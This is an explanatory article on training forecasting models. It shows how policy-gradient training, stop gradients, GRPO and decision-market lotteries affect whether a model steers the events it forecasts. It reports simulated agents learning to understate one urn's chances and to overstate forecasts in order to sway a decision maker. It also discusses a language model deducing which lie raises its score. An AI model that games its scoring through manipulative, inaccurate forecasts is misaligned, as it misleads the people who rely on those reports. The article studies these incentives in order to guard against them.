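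Suppose users keep asking new copies of the model until they get an answer they can read. Every copy can then infer that people will read some copy's forecast. If each copy treats the others' forecasts as fixed, the only forecast that is accurate when they all give it is 0.5, rather than 0.3. If each copy instead accounts for the fact that they will all give the same report, they can lower their expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.20 by all reporting 0 or all reporting 1, which restores the incentive that sealing was meant to remove.

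### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

Developers can also change how the model learns from its scores. Many training methods adjust the model in small steps along the gradient, the direction that raises the score. The result depends on whether the gradient includes the forecast's effect on the outcome.

If it does, training in the first example lowers the full penalty of 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p). This penalty is highest at the honest report of 0.5, so even a tiny deviation grows. A model that starts below 0.5 moves towards 0, and one that starts above it moves towards 1.

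The alternative is to treat the outcome as given. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, analyse this method, which is named after a software instruction that makes the gradient calculation treat some quantity as a constant. Under the Brier rule, the average adjustment is then proportional to

2[f(p) − p] = 0.4 − 0.8p.

This is positive below 0.5 and negative above it, so the model's report moves towards 0.5. If each round of training sets the report to the event's current probability, a model that starts at 0.9 goes to 0.74, then 0.644, then 0.586, and its distance from 0.5 shrinks by 40 per cent each time.

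The table compares the results in the first example, again assuming a 30 per cent chance if nobody reads the forecast.

| Training method | Final report | Event's probability once people read it | Expected Brier penalty once people read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits the model for its influence | 0 or 1 | 0.20 or 0.80 | 0.200 |
| Treats the outcome as given | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Scores only sealed forecasts | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.242 |

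The only method that produces an accurate published forecast has the worst average score, so developers who choose between trained models by their live scores would pick an inaccurate one. Treutlein and Hudson warn of a similar problem in automated searches for the best training settings. Searching for the highest total score can select settings that teach the model to influence outcomes, even if that influence is not factored into any training step.

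An honest forecast also isn't necessarily good for the world. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all fixed points. If training treats the outcome as given and takes small steps, a model that starts below 0.6 ends at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 ends at 0.9. Both final forecasts are accurate and have the same expected Brier penalty of 0.09, but the bank will probably survive in one case and suffer a run in the other. Treutlein and Hudson argue that a model trained this way is still safer than one that chooses between fixed points to suit its own score. They consider it safest to ask only about events that the forecast can't affect.

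### Which method do forecasting models use?

The two methods agree on past events, because a forecast can't influence an outcome that has already happened. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that a model trained on historical data may therefore learn to match its forecasts to its beliefs without learning to steer outcomes, since training never rewarded steering. This is plausible, but they also note that a model can pursue a different goal on new questions from the one its training rewarded.

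For training on live events, they distinguish between two methods. The first calculates the gradient of the score for the outcome that occurred, treating that outcome as given. The second, a policy gradient, tries out different forecasts and makes the ones that scored well more likely, so it credits a forecast for everything that followed from it, including any change in the outcome.

GRPO, which Turtel and colleagues and Ye and colleagues used on past events, is a policy-gradient method, but it compares several answers to the same question. If the developers score all of them on one shared outcome, subtracting the group's average removes the incentive to influence that outcome. Suppose the model answers 0.5 and 0.6 in the first example, and the developers publish one of these at random:

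- If they publish 0.6, the event's probability is 0.56, and the expected penalty for 0.6 is 0.002 lower than for 0.5.
- If they publish 0.5, the event's probability is 0.5, and the expected penalty for 0.6 is 0.01 higher.

On average 0.5 does better, so training moves the model towards the honest report. If each answer instead had its own readers and its own outcome, as it might in a simulation, 0.6 would have a penalty of 0.248 and 0.5 a penalty of 0.25, so training would favour 0.6 and continue towards 1. Developers would also have to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which pushes forecasts to the extremes even when those forecasts don't affect the outcome.

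Spreading influence among many forecasters has a similar effect. Treutlein and Hudson consider a market whose published forecast is a weighted average of its traders' reports. A trader with 1 per cent of the weight gains little by moving the outcome. In the first example, that trader's best report under the Brier rule is within 0.003 of the event's true probability. But a trader with a large weight can still distort the published forecast. The zero-sum competition in Hudson's joint scoring rules also reduces the reward for predictability, because a more predictable outcome helps every competitor.

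### Learning agents in a decision market

A model that advises on actions can influence which of its forecasts is scored, even if it can't change how any action would turn out. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated agents that learned to give such advice. In a bandit problem, a decision maker repeatedly chooses between options and sees only the result of the option it chose.

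In each round, the decision maker chose one of two urns, hoping to get a red-type urn. Two-thirds of the balls in a red-type urn were red, compared with one-third in a blue-type urn. Each urn started with a publicly known probability of being the red type. Each agent privately saw the colour of one ball from one urn, and the agents then took turns revising the forecasts for both urns. The decision maker chose the urn with the higher final forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other urn 10 per cent of the time. Each agent was paid for the improvement in the logarithmic score, divided by the probability with which the decision maker had chosen that urn.

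Wang and Pfeiffer compared groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15 agents with a single agent that saw all the same balls, and with an exact calculation of the correct probabilities. The groups' forecasts quickly became almost as accurate as the exact calculation, and their decisions were about as good as the single agent's. The single agent needed more training as the number of balls increased, but the groups did not. The groups and the single agent both did worse than a decision maker who knew the correct probabilities and always chose the better urn, because they had to take the other urn 10 per cent of the time.

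The agents learned by a policy-gradient method, so they received credit for influencing the choice of urn. Dividing the score by the probability of the choice made that influence worth nothing on average, and the agents learned to be honest.

The researchers then removed the lottery and always chose the urn with the higher forecast. A lone agent still learned to report honestly in most runs, but in others, after seeing a red ball from one urn, it learned to understate the other urn's chances. The agent could earn nothing from its new information unless the decision maker chose the urn it came from, so it lowered the forecast for the other, the same manipulation as in the solar and wind market.

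With three agents and no lottery, the first agent learned to overstate both urns' chances and earned far more than the others. The later agents corrected its forecasts, so the final forecasts were quite accurate and the decisions were about as good as with the lottery. In this simulation, removing the lottery therefore mainly changed how much each agent earned.

That result may depend on how limited the learners were. Each had only 12 adjustable numbers and learned by making small changes. An understatement too small to change the decision can only lower the agent's score, so the agent has to make a large change before manipulation raises its score. Wang and Pfeiffer say this is why agents never learned to understate an urn after seeing a blue ball, which would have required a much bigger lie. A language model that could read the decision rule might work out directly which lie would raise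 its score, so the honesty of these simple agents is weak evidence about how it would behave without the lottery.
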